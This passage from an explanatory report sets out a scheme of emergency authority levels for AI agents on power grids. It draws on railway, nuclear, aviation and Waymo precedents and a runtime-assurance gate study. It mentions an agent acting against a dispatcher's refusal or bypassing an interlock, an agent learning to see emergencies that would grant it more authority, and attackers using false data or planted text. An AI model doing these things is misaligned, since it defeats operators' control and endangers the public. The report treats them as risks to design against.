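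On a railway, the usual case is a signal that fails and stays red. A driver who stops at it may not decide alone that the signal is wrong. On British railways, the driver contacts the signaller, who establishes that the train can safely proceed and authorises the driver to pass that particular signal. The driver repeats the message back, then moves slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction.

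This authority sets aside one of the railway's main protections against collision, so it covers only one train and one signal. It also requires both the signaller and the driver, because neither can safely replace the other. The signaller can see which other trains are nearby but not the track in front of the driver, while the driver can see that track but not a train beyond the next bend. They usually have time to talk because the train is stopped.

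Nuclear operators face stricter technical limits but may also depart from them in an emergency. US regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows them to take reasonable action outside a plant's licence conditions or technical specifications. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, updated to July 2026, contain a parallel rule for plants licensed under a newer part of the regulations. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Staff do not have to prove that no such action exists, which could take hours. Someone with the required authority must approve the departure beforehand.

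Under 50.54(y), the person who makes the decision must be "as a minimum" a licensed senior operator, who holds a higher grade of reactor licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) interprets this as a minimum rank, so a senior operator may decide alone. If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them, even if they have no operator's licence, and they do not need a senior operator's agreement.

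An industry template had gone further, requiring the emergency director to obtain a senior operator's approval. The commission allowed plants to keep that arrangement but did not require it. Its interpretation keeps the chain of command clear and avoids deadlock between two people. But the final decision may rest with a manager who knows less about operating the reactor than the operator they overrule. A company can reduce that risk by requiring the manager to consult the operator when there is time.

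### What the rules have in common

These rules developed separately, but each specifies who may use the power, when, and within what limits, and makes its use visible to others. The table compares the rules on these four points.

| Situation | Who declares it | Who may act | What they may set aside | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage in Texas | ERCOT's operators | ERCOT orders; transmission companies disconnect | Customers' supply | Other grid companies; the Department of Energy |
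| Order under section 202(c) | Secretary of Energy | The grid operator or plant named in the order | Limits named in the order, such as pollution permits | The order is public |
| Emergency in flight | Pilot | Pilot | Flight rules, as far as the emergency requires | Air traffic control at once; the regulator on request |
| Signal stuck at red | No declaration needed | Driver, with the signaller's authority | One red signal, for one train | Staff who repair the signal |
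| Emergency at a reactor | The person who approves the action | Plant staff, with approval from a senior operator or someone above | Licence conditions and technical specifications | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

The triggers vary most in how much judgement they require. ERCOT's operators compared reserves with a threshold, while a pilot has to recognise an emergency. A threshold is quicker to apply and easier to check later, but it depends on accurate data. Investigators found that some companies acting for Texas power plants had been slow to update their reserve figures during the emergency, so ERCOT's screens could show reserves that no longer existed. A pilot can take account of smoke, noise or an unusual vibration that no rule mentions, but two pilots may judge the same situation differently.

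Whether someone may act alone depends partly on how much time there is, who has the necessary information and who bears the risk. A pilot with seconds to act decides alone. ERCOT's operators also decided alone, although other companies had to carry out their orders. The railway requires two people because each knows something the other doesn't, and MISO needed its neighbours' consent because the risk would have fallen on their grids. A second person can catch a mistake, but can also be slow, unreachable or wrong. The airline rule addresses this by requiring the flight dispatcher to consult the pilot if possible and allowing the dispatcher to act alone only when the connection fails.

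## Emergency levels for an AI agent

The emergency rules for pilots, signallers and grid operators give powers to people. An AI agent has no such powers unless a company grants them, and the company must decide beforehand whether a disturbance changes what the agent may do. It can record this decision as a set of authority levels. Each level is a standing rule that sets which actions the agent may prepare or take in a given state of the system, and who must approve them.

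### Three meanings of "override"

People use the word "override" for three quite different things.

**A person overrides the agent.** The dispatcher refuses a proposal, cancels an approval before the action gate sends the command, or withdraws the agent. She can do this without an emergency or anyone's permission. The override has to take effect at the gate, because an order typed to the agent works only if the agent obeys it. The override stops only future commands, so a breaker that has already opened stays open until someone closes it.

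**A person lifts a normal limit on the agent.** A supervisor might let the agent shift generation for the next half hour without getting approval for each change. This raises the agent's authority level, but the supervisor can't give the agent more authority than he has. If he isn't allowed to load a power line beyond its owner's limits, the agent isn't either.

**The agent acts against a person or a safety interlock.** For example, it opens a breaker after the dispatcher has refused, or finds a way to reach the equipment that bypasses a blocking device.

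Designers normally rule out the last of these. Refusals and interlocks exist to stop the agent when it is wrong, and an agent that misreads the grid may be as confident as one that reads it correctly. If confidence entitled the agent to proceed, it would override these safeguards in many of the cases they were built for. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, lists the bypassing of safety processes among the main risks of AI in OT. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

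The dispatcher can also be wrong. Suppose she refuses the generation shift at 18:04 because she has misread line B's limit as 600 MW. An agent that accepts her refusal may let the line fail. It can still alert a supervisor, who has the authority to overrule her, but the supervisor may not answer in time. For such cases, a company can install conventional equipment with one fixed response, such as automatic train protection. This equipment can override a person's decision, but engineers chose and tested its response in advance, and no AI agent decides when to use it.

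### More requests than people can answer

The best argument for giving an agent more authority in an emergency is that there are more decisions to approve but the same number of people available to approve them. On a grid, delaying any of these decisions can cause harm.

Suppose AI systems send 40 requests for approval a minute and the staff can answer 10. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so 300 requests are waiting after ten minutes. If the staff answer in order, the next request will wait 30 minutes. In general, a request sent *t* minutes after the surge begins waits 3*t* minutes, so any request sent after the first five minutes would wait longer than the 15 minutes that line B can bear its overload.

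Doubling the staff would still leave 200 requests after ten minutes and a 10-minute wait. If requests fell to 5 a minute after the first ten minutes, the original staff would still need another hour to clear the backlog. Answering the most urgent requests first helps only if someone can identify them without reading every request.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), a sister company of Google, told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless taxis operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. The staff advise the car but do not take control of it, according to Axios'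 *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but confirms that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and that the delays contributed to congestion. Waymo had set its confirmation rules during early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

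According to the later filing, requests began to exceed their usual volume markedly at about 17:00, and Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car then drove on by itself. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, report these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

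*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. Reports peaked between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service.

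Waymo's account and the city's differ in places. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours. But the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 14:20, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. That car may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved, while the city documented at least four.

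Waymo's accounts don't include the number of requests or how long each one waited, so the size of the backlog is unknown. KQED reports that in March 2026 the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If it had a similar number of operators in December, requests would have outnumbered them once one in ten of the 829 cars requested help at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

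One remedy is to have more remote staff available. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo also reduced the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an alert, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region need not contact remote staff at dark signals.

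This change gives the cars more authority during an emergency by replacing many separate confirmations with one company decision. How much it reduces safety depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car to wait, a figure Waymo's accounts do not include. If staff almost always let the car proceed, the confirmations mostly added delay.

Some decisions also depend on one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to release particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. A grid agent that sends each proposal separately would create the same problem, because one switching action can make another unnecessary or dangerous.

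### Why an emergency may call for less authority

An agent is also least likely to have relevant experience in an emergency. Hundreds of correct proposals on ordinary days are weak evidence of how it will perform in an ice storm that has broken six lines. The data may be worse too, as in Texas, where some reserve figures on ERCOT's screens were out of date. An attacker could use false data to imitate an emergency and make a company loosen the agent's limits.

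Mistakes also do more harm when the grid has no margin left, and the same software can repeat a mistake at many substations within seconds. CISA's guidance advises caution with AI that directly influences control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". A dispatcher may also need time to understand what has happened, which is harder if an agent keeps changing the grid.

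Waymo gave its cars less authority when the danger was flooding. In May 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and in November several of its taxis stalled during heavy rain in San Francisco. The company suspended its Bay Area service before the next forecast storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

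The two responses are consistent, because the cars had a rule for dark signals and had applied it thousands of times, but their software had misjudged standing water. Waymo could also keep its cars off the road at little risk to anyone, whereas a grid company that withdraws an agent still has to run the grid.

How much an agent is allowed to do in an emergency should therefore depend less on how serious the emergency is than on whether the developers have tested the agent on this kind of disturbance, whether the data are sound, and whether people can undo the action. During a storm, for example, a company could let an agent shift generation without approval but require two people to approve any disconnection of customers.

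### Five levels: an illustration

The scheme below is an invented example, not an industry standard. A company would have to base the times on its own equipment and drills.

| Level | Trigger | Who authorises it | What the agent may do | Expiry | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Withdrawn | Signs of tampering, or an attempt by the agent to exceed its level | Any operator; the gate can also impose it automatically | Nothing | None; the agent must pass the return-to-service checks | Before the agent returns |
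| 1. Analysis only | Doubtful measurements, or a disturbance unlike any in testing | Dispatcher; the gate can also impose it when data checks fail | Read data, run the network model and answer questions | When the dispatcher confirms that the cause has gone | At the end of the shift |
| 2. Proposals with single approval | Normal operation | The company, in its standing rules | Submit commands that each wait for the dispatcher's approval | Each approval lapses after two minutes | Monthly, on a sample |
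| 3. Pre-approved reversible actions | Sound data, a tested kind of disturbance, and more proposals than the dispatcher can review in time | Shift supervisor | Carry out actions on a list agreed beforehand, if they pass the gate's checks | 30 minutes | Every action, within a day |
| 4. Time-limited action within fixed bounds | The conditions for level 3, and a need for adjustments faster than people can approve them | Shift supervisor, with the consent of any neighbouring company affected | Choose the size and timing of named kinds of action, within fixed limits | 10 minutes | By someone outside the control room, before anyone uses level 4 again |

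When level 3 or 4 expires, the agent returns to level 2, or to a lower level if one of those triggers applies. The supervisor may renew level 3 once. A manager who is not on the shift must approve any further renewal, so that the same people cannot keep extending it.

The agent is recommend-only at levels 0 to 2 but not at levels 3 and 4. A company that wants a recommend-only agent under all conditions therefore has to stop at level 2 and accept the risk of a backlog.

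"Reversible" needs a strict definition for level 3. An operator can close a breaker seconds after opening it, but customers who lost power in between have already been harmed. An action belongs on the list only if someone can undo it within a stated time and it is unlikely to harm anyone in the meantime. A modest shift of generation between two plants could qualify, but opening breaker 27 would not, because it leaves the town dependent on a single line.

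### Why the agent may request a level but not declare one

If the agent could declare level 3, its level 2 limits would apply only while it judged conditions normal. One wrong breaker reading could then cause a wrong diagnosis and give the agent the authority to act on it. Training could make this worse, since an agent that is rewarded for clearing overloads may learn to see emergencies whenever extra authority would help.

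A request leaves the decision to the supervisor. It should list the measurements behind it, the actions the agent proposes and the time it needs. The supervisor should confirm at least one of the facts from another source, for example by telephoning a power plant. If he doesn't answer, the level stays as it is. One request for level 3 can replace dozens of requests for separate approvals, so the supervisor is less likely than the dispatcher to face a backlog.

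The agent may lower its own level without asking. If it does so by mistake, the dispatcher loses its help but keeps control of the grid. The agent should still finish any plan in progress or stop it at a safe point.

This arrangement fails if the supervisor is unreachable when the dispatcher has too many decisions to make. A company could let conventional software declare level 3 when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, much as ERCOT bases its alerts on its level of reserves. People would choose the threshold, and the agent could not change it. But faulty measurements could trigger level 3 needlessly or fail to trigger it when it is needed.

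### The overloaded line at different levels

In the original case the agent works at level 2. The generation shift relieves line B in time if the dispatcher approves it by 18:05, so a higher level would have almost no benefit.

Suppose a storm has also overloaded other lines, and the agent has 12 proposals for a dispatcher who needs a minute to review each. If the proposal for line B is tenth in the queue, she finishes reviewing it at 18:11, six minutes too late to shift generation. At 18:02 the agent requests level 3. The supervisor telephones the southern plant, confirms that it can raise its output, and authorises the level at 18:03. The shift is on the list, so the agent starts it immediately and completes it by 18:13. The dispatcher can review the proposals that are not on the list.

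If nothing happens until 18:06, the southern plant can add only 90 MW by 18:15, which takes 36 MW off line B and leaves it at 504 MW. Cutting another 10 MW of demand from southern factories that have agreed to such reductions would remove the last 4 MW if northern plants reduced their output to match. The dispatcher could approve this combination as one plan at level 2. Level 4 becomes useful only if the cut has to change every few seconds to follow southern demand. The supervisor could then let the agent vary the factories' demand by up to 30 MW until 18:16, but only the dispatcher could disconnect households.

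If the meters on line B disagreed, the agent would drop to level 1. It could compare the readings with the network model and tell the dispatcher which ones did not fit. She would choose the remedy and instruct the power plants herself. This would be slower, but the agent's plan would have relied on a flow that nobody could confirm.

### Lost communications

If the link between the dispatcher and the gate fails while the agent is at level 3, the agent cannot tell whether she approves of what it is doing, and she may no longer be able to stop it. Losing contact should therefore never raise the agent's level. If she has no other way to stop the agent, the gate should let it reach the next safe stopping point and then drop it to level 1. Power plants would keep following their last instructions, relays would continue to protect the equipment, and the dispatcher would telephone the plants.

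Line B might stay overloaded longer as a result, but other people would know what the agent was going to do. Similarly, pilots who lose radio contact follow a published procedure so that controllers can predict their route.

An unanswered phone line also counts as a lost connection. When San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline, they often couldn't reach a person. According to KQED, a California law requires driverless-car companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

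### An incapacitated operator

Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, sells an emergency system called Autoland that can land a light aircraft without a pilot. A passenger or pilot can start it with a button. It also takes control by itself, without anyone on board declaring an emergency, if the pilot does not touch the controls for a set period or the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts messages, lands and shuts down the engines.

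Garmin's Autoland was first used in service on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. Both pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They were in cloud and icing conditions above mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and decided to leave the system on. They monitored it, ready to take over, until it landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

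Autoland also broadcast "pilot incapacitation", although neither pilot was incapacitated. Its sensors had detected a loss of pressure, which the designers had treated as a sign that the pilots might be unconscious. The controller held other aircraft and cleared the plane to land on any runway, which was sensible whether or not the pilots were incapacitated. A better message would have reported the loss of pressure without claiming to know the pilots' condition. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the FAA's account, which mentions lost communication with air traffic control but not incapacitation. The pilots could not keep the parts of the system they wanted and switch off the rest, and the aircraft's operator called its function "binary (all-or-nothing)".

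Autoland is consistent with the rule that an agent may only request more authority, because its makers fixed the triggers and the task in advance. Its task also has a clear end point, when the aircraft has stopped on a runway. An agent that took over from an unconscious dispatcher would have no such end point, since the grid has to keep running. If a dispatcher doesn't respond to an alarm within a minute, the software should call the supervisor, a second dispatcher and the backup control centre. The agent would stay at level 2 and send its proposals to whichever of them takes over.

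### Two authorities give opposite orders

At 18:04 the regional coordinator orders the agent to open breaker 27, but the dispatcher has told it to keep the breaker closed. The agent should not decide whom to obey. The company can avoid this conflict by assigning each piece of equipment to one person at a time and programming the gate to accept approvals only from that person. If the coordinator has legal authority over the dispatcher, the coordinator orders her to open the breaker, and she approves the command.

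If two authorised people disagree about the agent's authority level, the lower level applies. This rule cannot settle a dispute about whether to open the breaker, because neither choice is clearly the cautious one. Opening it puts the town at risk, and leaving it closed may lose line B. The people involved have to discuss it, and the company should set a deadline after which the decision of the person assigned to the breaker stands.

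### Disconnecting the agent

Fallback is the planned return to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI system fails or someone withdraws it. In its guidance, CISA asks companies to build in this fallback, set thresholds for switching, and include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their existing incident plans. The guidance does not recommend particular thresholds.

An operator should disconnect the agent by revoking its access at the gate. This must work without the agent's cooperation and without an internet connection to its supplier. The gate should also cancel approvals that have not yet released a command and list commands whose results are still unknown. Otherwise the dispatcher could disconnect the agent at 18:04, expect no further action, and then see a breaker open at 18:05.

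Other software may also depend on the agent. If the dispatch program uses the agent's demand forecast, disconnecting the agent leaves that program with an old forecast or none. CISA tells companies to keep an inventory of components that rely on AI, which would show them in advance where they need a conventional substitute.

Manual operation needs enough people, and withdrawing the agent gives them its work when they are already busy. A company that cuts its night shift from three dispatchers to one because the agent handles routine work may no longer have enough people to take over. The emergency can also disrupt the manual fallback. Waymo had started calling cars back at about 15:00 that day because its facilities had lost power. Its roadside crews and tow trucks eventually retrieved 62 stopped cars, according to KQED.

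### Drills and return to service

Drills can show whether a fallback works before anyone depends on it. In a simulator, an instructor could disconnect the agent halfway through a generation shift and time how long the dispatcher takes to find out what it has done and finish the work. The exercise should also overload the telephone lines and the approval queue, because testing one request at a time would not have revealed Waymo's problem. San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. The agencies had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline during another emergency and got no effective response.

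The end of an emergency is not enough reason to reconnect an agent. Waymo resumed its service on 21 December, except where the power was still off, and announced on 23 December that it was rolling out software changes. Restoring the traffic lights had removed the immediate cause of the requests, but another large power cut in those two days could have produced the same backlog.

Before a grid company puts an agent back into service, it should at least require the following:

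- Engineers have found the cause and corrected it, or have blocked the actions it affected.
- Operators have checked the measurements and breaker positions against the equipment.
- The agent has passed a replay of the emergency, including the moment when it failed.
- Someone who was not responsible for the failure has approved the return.

The agent could then restart at level 1, where staff can compare its analysis with their own, and move to level 2 after a set number of shifts without a serious error. A few quiet shifts would not test how it behaves in a disturbance, so the company should restore levels 3 and 4 only after new simulator trials. If the engineers cannot find the cause, the agent can stay at level 1 indefinitely.

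## Automatic action when there is no time for approval

Protection relays and collision-avoidance equipment act without anyone's approval because people would be too slow. To give an AI agent the same freedom, a company would have to show that the agent has the properties that make such equipment acceptable, or pass the agent's actions through a check that has them.

### Equipment that already acts alone

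A protection relay detects faults by comparing the current and voltage at one place with fixed settings, and opens a breaker to isolate them. If that breaker sticks, a backup relay opens others a fraction of a second later. This cuts off more of the grid than necessary but still isolates the fault.

In continental Europe, automatic load shedding typically disconnects a first block of customers when grid frequency falls to 49 hertz, and further blocks at each step below that. The relays that trigger it measure only frequency, so they respond in the same way whatever caused the fall.

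A remedial action scheme is a pre-set response to a specific fault. Engineers install one where simulations show that losing a particular component would cause trouble too quickly for an operator to deal with. For the overloaded-line case, a company could build a scheme that operates if line A opens and the flow on line B rises above 500 MW. It would disconnect 100 MW of northern generation and 100 MW of demand at southern factories that have agreed to it, reducing the flow on line B from 540 to 500 MW in about a second. The dispatcher might have preferred to shift generation over ten minutes but would have no chance to choose that, which is a reason to use such schemes only where no milder remedy is fast enough.

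The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will meet, and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS would qualify as recommend-only because a pilot still moves the controls, but no air traffic controller approves the instruction first.

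### What makes this acceptable

These systems all have a narrow trigger, usually one or a few measurements crossing a set value. Their logic is fixed, so the same measurements always produce the same response. Engineers have studied that response beforehand in simulations of the faults it is meant for. They also know that the equipment can fail either by doing nothing when it should act or by acting when it shouldn't, and they can plan for both.

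AI systems share these properties only in part.

| Property | Conventional scheme | Trained control policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | A few measurements cross set values | A change in any of hundreds of measurements may alter its choice | Messages and documents can prompt an action, as well as measurements |
| Fixed logic | Engineers can read the rule | Fixed after training, but nobody can read it as a rule | Its answer may vary between runs and after the supplier updates the model |
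| Prior study | Engineers simulate each response to the faults it covers | Engineers can list every action, but not every situation | Without a gate, engineers can list neither |
| Known failure behaviour | Fails to act, or acts needlessly | May choose a wrong action in an unfamiliar situation | May also misread a limit, invent a fact or follow planted text |

Narrowing an AI system's task makes it more like conventional equipment. A policy that may only decide when to connect three named pieces of equipment is much easier to study than an agent with access to every breaker. Conventional equipment can also fall short of these standards, as it did in Spain in 2025.

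### The Iberian blackout, second by second

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies that succeeded UCTE, and published its final report in March 2026.

The cause lay in reactive power, a part of alternating current that delivers no energy but affects voltage. A surplus of it pushes voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb the surplus. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so voltage also tends to rise when the flow on them falls.

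ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its report, gives the times from 12:32:57 to 12:33:21. The earlier and later steps come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the same report. The last column is an inference from the times.

| Time | What happened | What a person could still influence |
|---|---|---|
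| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which stops the swings but raises voltage | The choice of measures, and steps to offset the higher voltage |
| By 12:32 | The swings have stopped and voltage is below 420 kV | How many shunt reactors are connected |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW | At most, a switching action already prepared |
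| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation | Almost nothing |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW trips near Badajoz | Nothing |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW trips in five provinces | Nothing |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe | Nothing |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all open | Nothing |
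| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects | Nothing |

Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Overvoltage relays then disconnected other plants, which stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further. Each relay had a narrow trigger and fixed logic and protected the equipment it was attached to, but together the relays spread the failure. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some plants had relay settings below the required voltage, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Nobody had adequately studied how these relays would behave together.

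Load shedding worked as designed from 12:33:19 but could not stop the collapse, because frequency triggered it and the underlying problem was voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, adds that disconnecting customers at low frequency can sometimes worsen excessive voltage. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored the review and have an interest in who is blamed.

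Voltage stayed above 110% of its nominal level for 16 seconds, according to the section of the panel's report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). This excess helped bring down the grids of Spain and Portugal, but it was too short to count as a voltage violation under Europe's incident classification, which counts one only after 30 seconds.

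Operators had more influence before 12:32. They switched shunt reactors by hand, and had disconnected some during the swings because voltage was too low. By 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest manually. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Control-room software often recalculates the state of the grid only every five or ten minutes, so it can fall behind when many such actions happen quickly. pv magazine, a solar industry publication, reports that the operators also couldn't see, in real time, the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were providing.

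More reactors might not have been enough. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintains that its defence systems acted as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. It argues that reactors, which are either on or off, cannot replace generators that continuously adjust to the voltage. Red Eléctrica is defending its own conduct, but the panel recommended both automatic switching of reactors and, wherever possible, voltage control by generators.

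Dropping the approval step would have helped an AI agent very little in the final seconds. The agent in the experiment on the Greek grid model typically took about two seconds to answer, and in Spain only three seconds separated the trips near Badajoz from the loss of synchronism. An agent could have connected reactors in the 57 seconds after 12:32:00, but so could a simple voltage relay, whose behaviour engineers could study in advance. An agent would have been most useful in the preceding half hour, when it could have warned that the measures against the swings were raising the voltage. An operator would have had minutes to act on that warning, so a recommend-only agent could have given it.

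Other disturbances leave more time. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a broken wire disconnected a Czech line that day, and a loss of generation began to increase overloads "a couple of minutes" later. An operator could approve a prepared action in that time but probably could not study a new one.

### Überlingen: two instructions, one aircraft

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point above Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague was resting, a practice the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated for years on quiet nights. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

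- **21:34:42.** TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic.
- **21:34:49.** The controller, who has noticed the conflict late, begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- **21:34:56.** TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. In the same second, the Tupolev's crew starts to descend.
- **21:34:59.** The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down.
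- **21:35:03.** The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on TCAS's instruction.
- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed TCAS, or if there had been no TCAS and the Tupolev had descended while the Boeing stayed level. It happened because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and also descended. The controller had repeated his instruction without knowing that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend.

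The BFU found that one immediate cause was the Tupolev crew's decision to descend, contrary to the TCAS instruction, but it also found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The international regulations on how pilots should respond were also ambiguous, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Those regulations now give a TCAS instruction priority over the controller's, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website.

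That priority makes sense because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft and updates its advice from direct measurements, while a controller has to notice the conflict and speak to each crew in turn. Automatic systems should not always take priority, though. The Spanish overvoltage relays also acted without waiting for anyone, but they did not coordinate with one another.

A grid agent could end up in the controller's position. Suppose a remedial action scheme disconnects northern generators just as the agent sends a switching command based on readings from five seconds earlier. The two actions may be harmful together even if each is sound on its own. The company should decide beforehand which takes priority, and once a scheme operates, the gate should hold the agent's commands until the software has a new estimate of the grid's state.

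### Runtime assurance

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will always choose a safe action, but runtime assurance avoids the need for such a proof. An unverified controller proposes each action, and a much simpler program, which engineers can verify, checks the action before it reaches the equipment. If the action fails the check, the program blocks or replaces it. The gates described earlier enforced a person's approval, while a runtime assurance gate predicts the command's effect on the grid.

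Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, applies this idea to grid agents. Let *x* be the estimated state of the grid, *a* the proposed action, *f*(*x*, *a*) the state that the network model predicts after the action, and *S* the set of safe states. The release rule is:

*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is well formed and *f*(*x*, *a*) lies in *S*; otherwise *G*(*x*, *a*) = 0.

The gate releases a command only when *G* is 1. A well-formed command has a permitted type, names real equipment and gives numbers within range. A state is in *S* if the grid remains connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and disconnected demand stays within set limits, including one for critical customers. If a command fails the check, the gate takes no action on the grid, lists the limits the command would break and alerts a person or a separately certified controller.

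In the overloaded-line case, opening breaker 27 would pass this rule, because the network model predicts 480 MW on line B and no part of the grid would be cut off. The rule allows leaving a town dependent on one line because *S* contains no N-1 requirement, though a designer could add one.

The rule can also block helpful actions when the grid is already outside its limits. Line B is carrying 540 MW, and shifting 100 MW of generation would bring it down to 500 MW, which the gate allows. If the agent submits the shift as two 50 MW steps, the gate blocks the first because it would leave line B at 520 MW, and the line stays at 540 MW. A gate for emergencies would need to use the line's 15-minute limit, or accept actions that reduce an existing overload without creating another.

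### What TwinGridShield's zero means

Rafy tested the gate on a standard test grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. The grid came without suitable line limits, so he assigned them. A random program, not a language model, proposed one action at a time. In 500 trials that represented an attack, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe action with a probability of 84%, and it proposed 421 unsafe actions.

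A format check released all 421 commands because they were all well formed. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the accompanying text released 210. TwinGridShield released none, and each check typically took less than a millisecond. In another 500 trials without an attack, it released every safe proposal.

However, the program that labelled actions as safe or unsafe used the same network model, grid state and limits as the gate. The zero therefore shows that Rafy programmed the rule correctly, but it could not reveal an error in the model, because the gate and the labels would both have had the same error.

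Rafy then gave the gate slightly wrong information about the grid. In one test, the real demand at each point differed randomly from the measured value. In the other, every line's real limit was lower than the limit in the model. The gate now accepted some of the unsafe actions:

| Size of the error | Demand wrong by up to this much | Real line limits lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% accepted | 10.24% accepted |
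| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand partly cancel out because some points draw more than expected and others less, but the errors in line limits were all in the same direction. If line B could really carry only 400 MW, the gate would still release the command to open breaker 27, which would leave the line 20% overloaded at 480 MW.

TwinGridShield comes with a proof that, under three assumptions, no released command leads to a state outside *S*. Every command must pass through the gate, the equipment must execute only released commands, and the network model must predict the relevant state exactly. The first two assumptions held throughout these tests, but the third failed because Rafy counts equipment limits as part of the state, so a wrong limit breaks the assumption even when the predicted flow is correct. An attacker could also break it by altering the measurements.

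With a safety margin that set every line limit 20% below the model's, the gate would catch the overloads caused by Rafy's error in the limits. But it would also block the opening of breaker 27 in the normal case, when line B can carry 500 MW and the action is useful. Rafy treats this trade-off as an operating policy decision.

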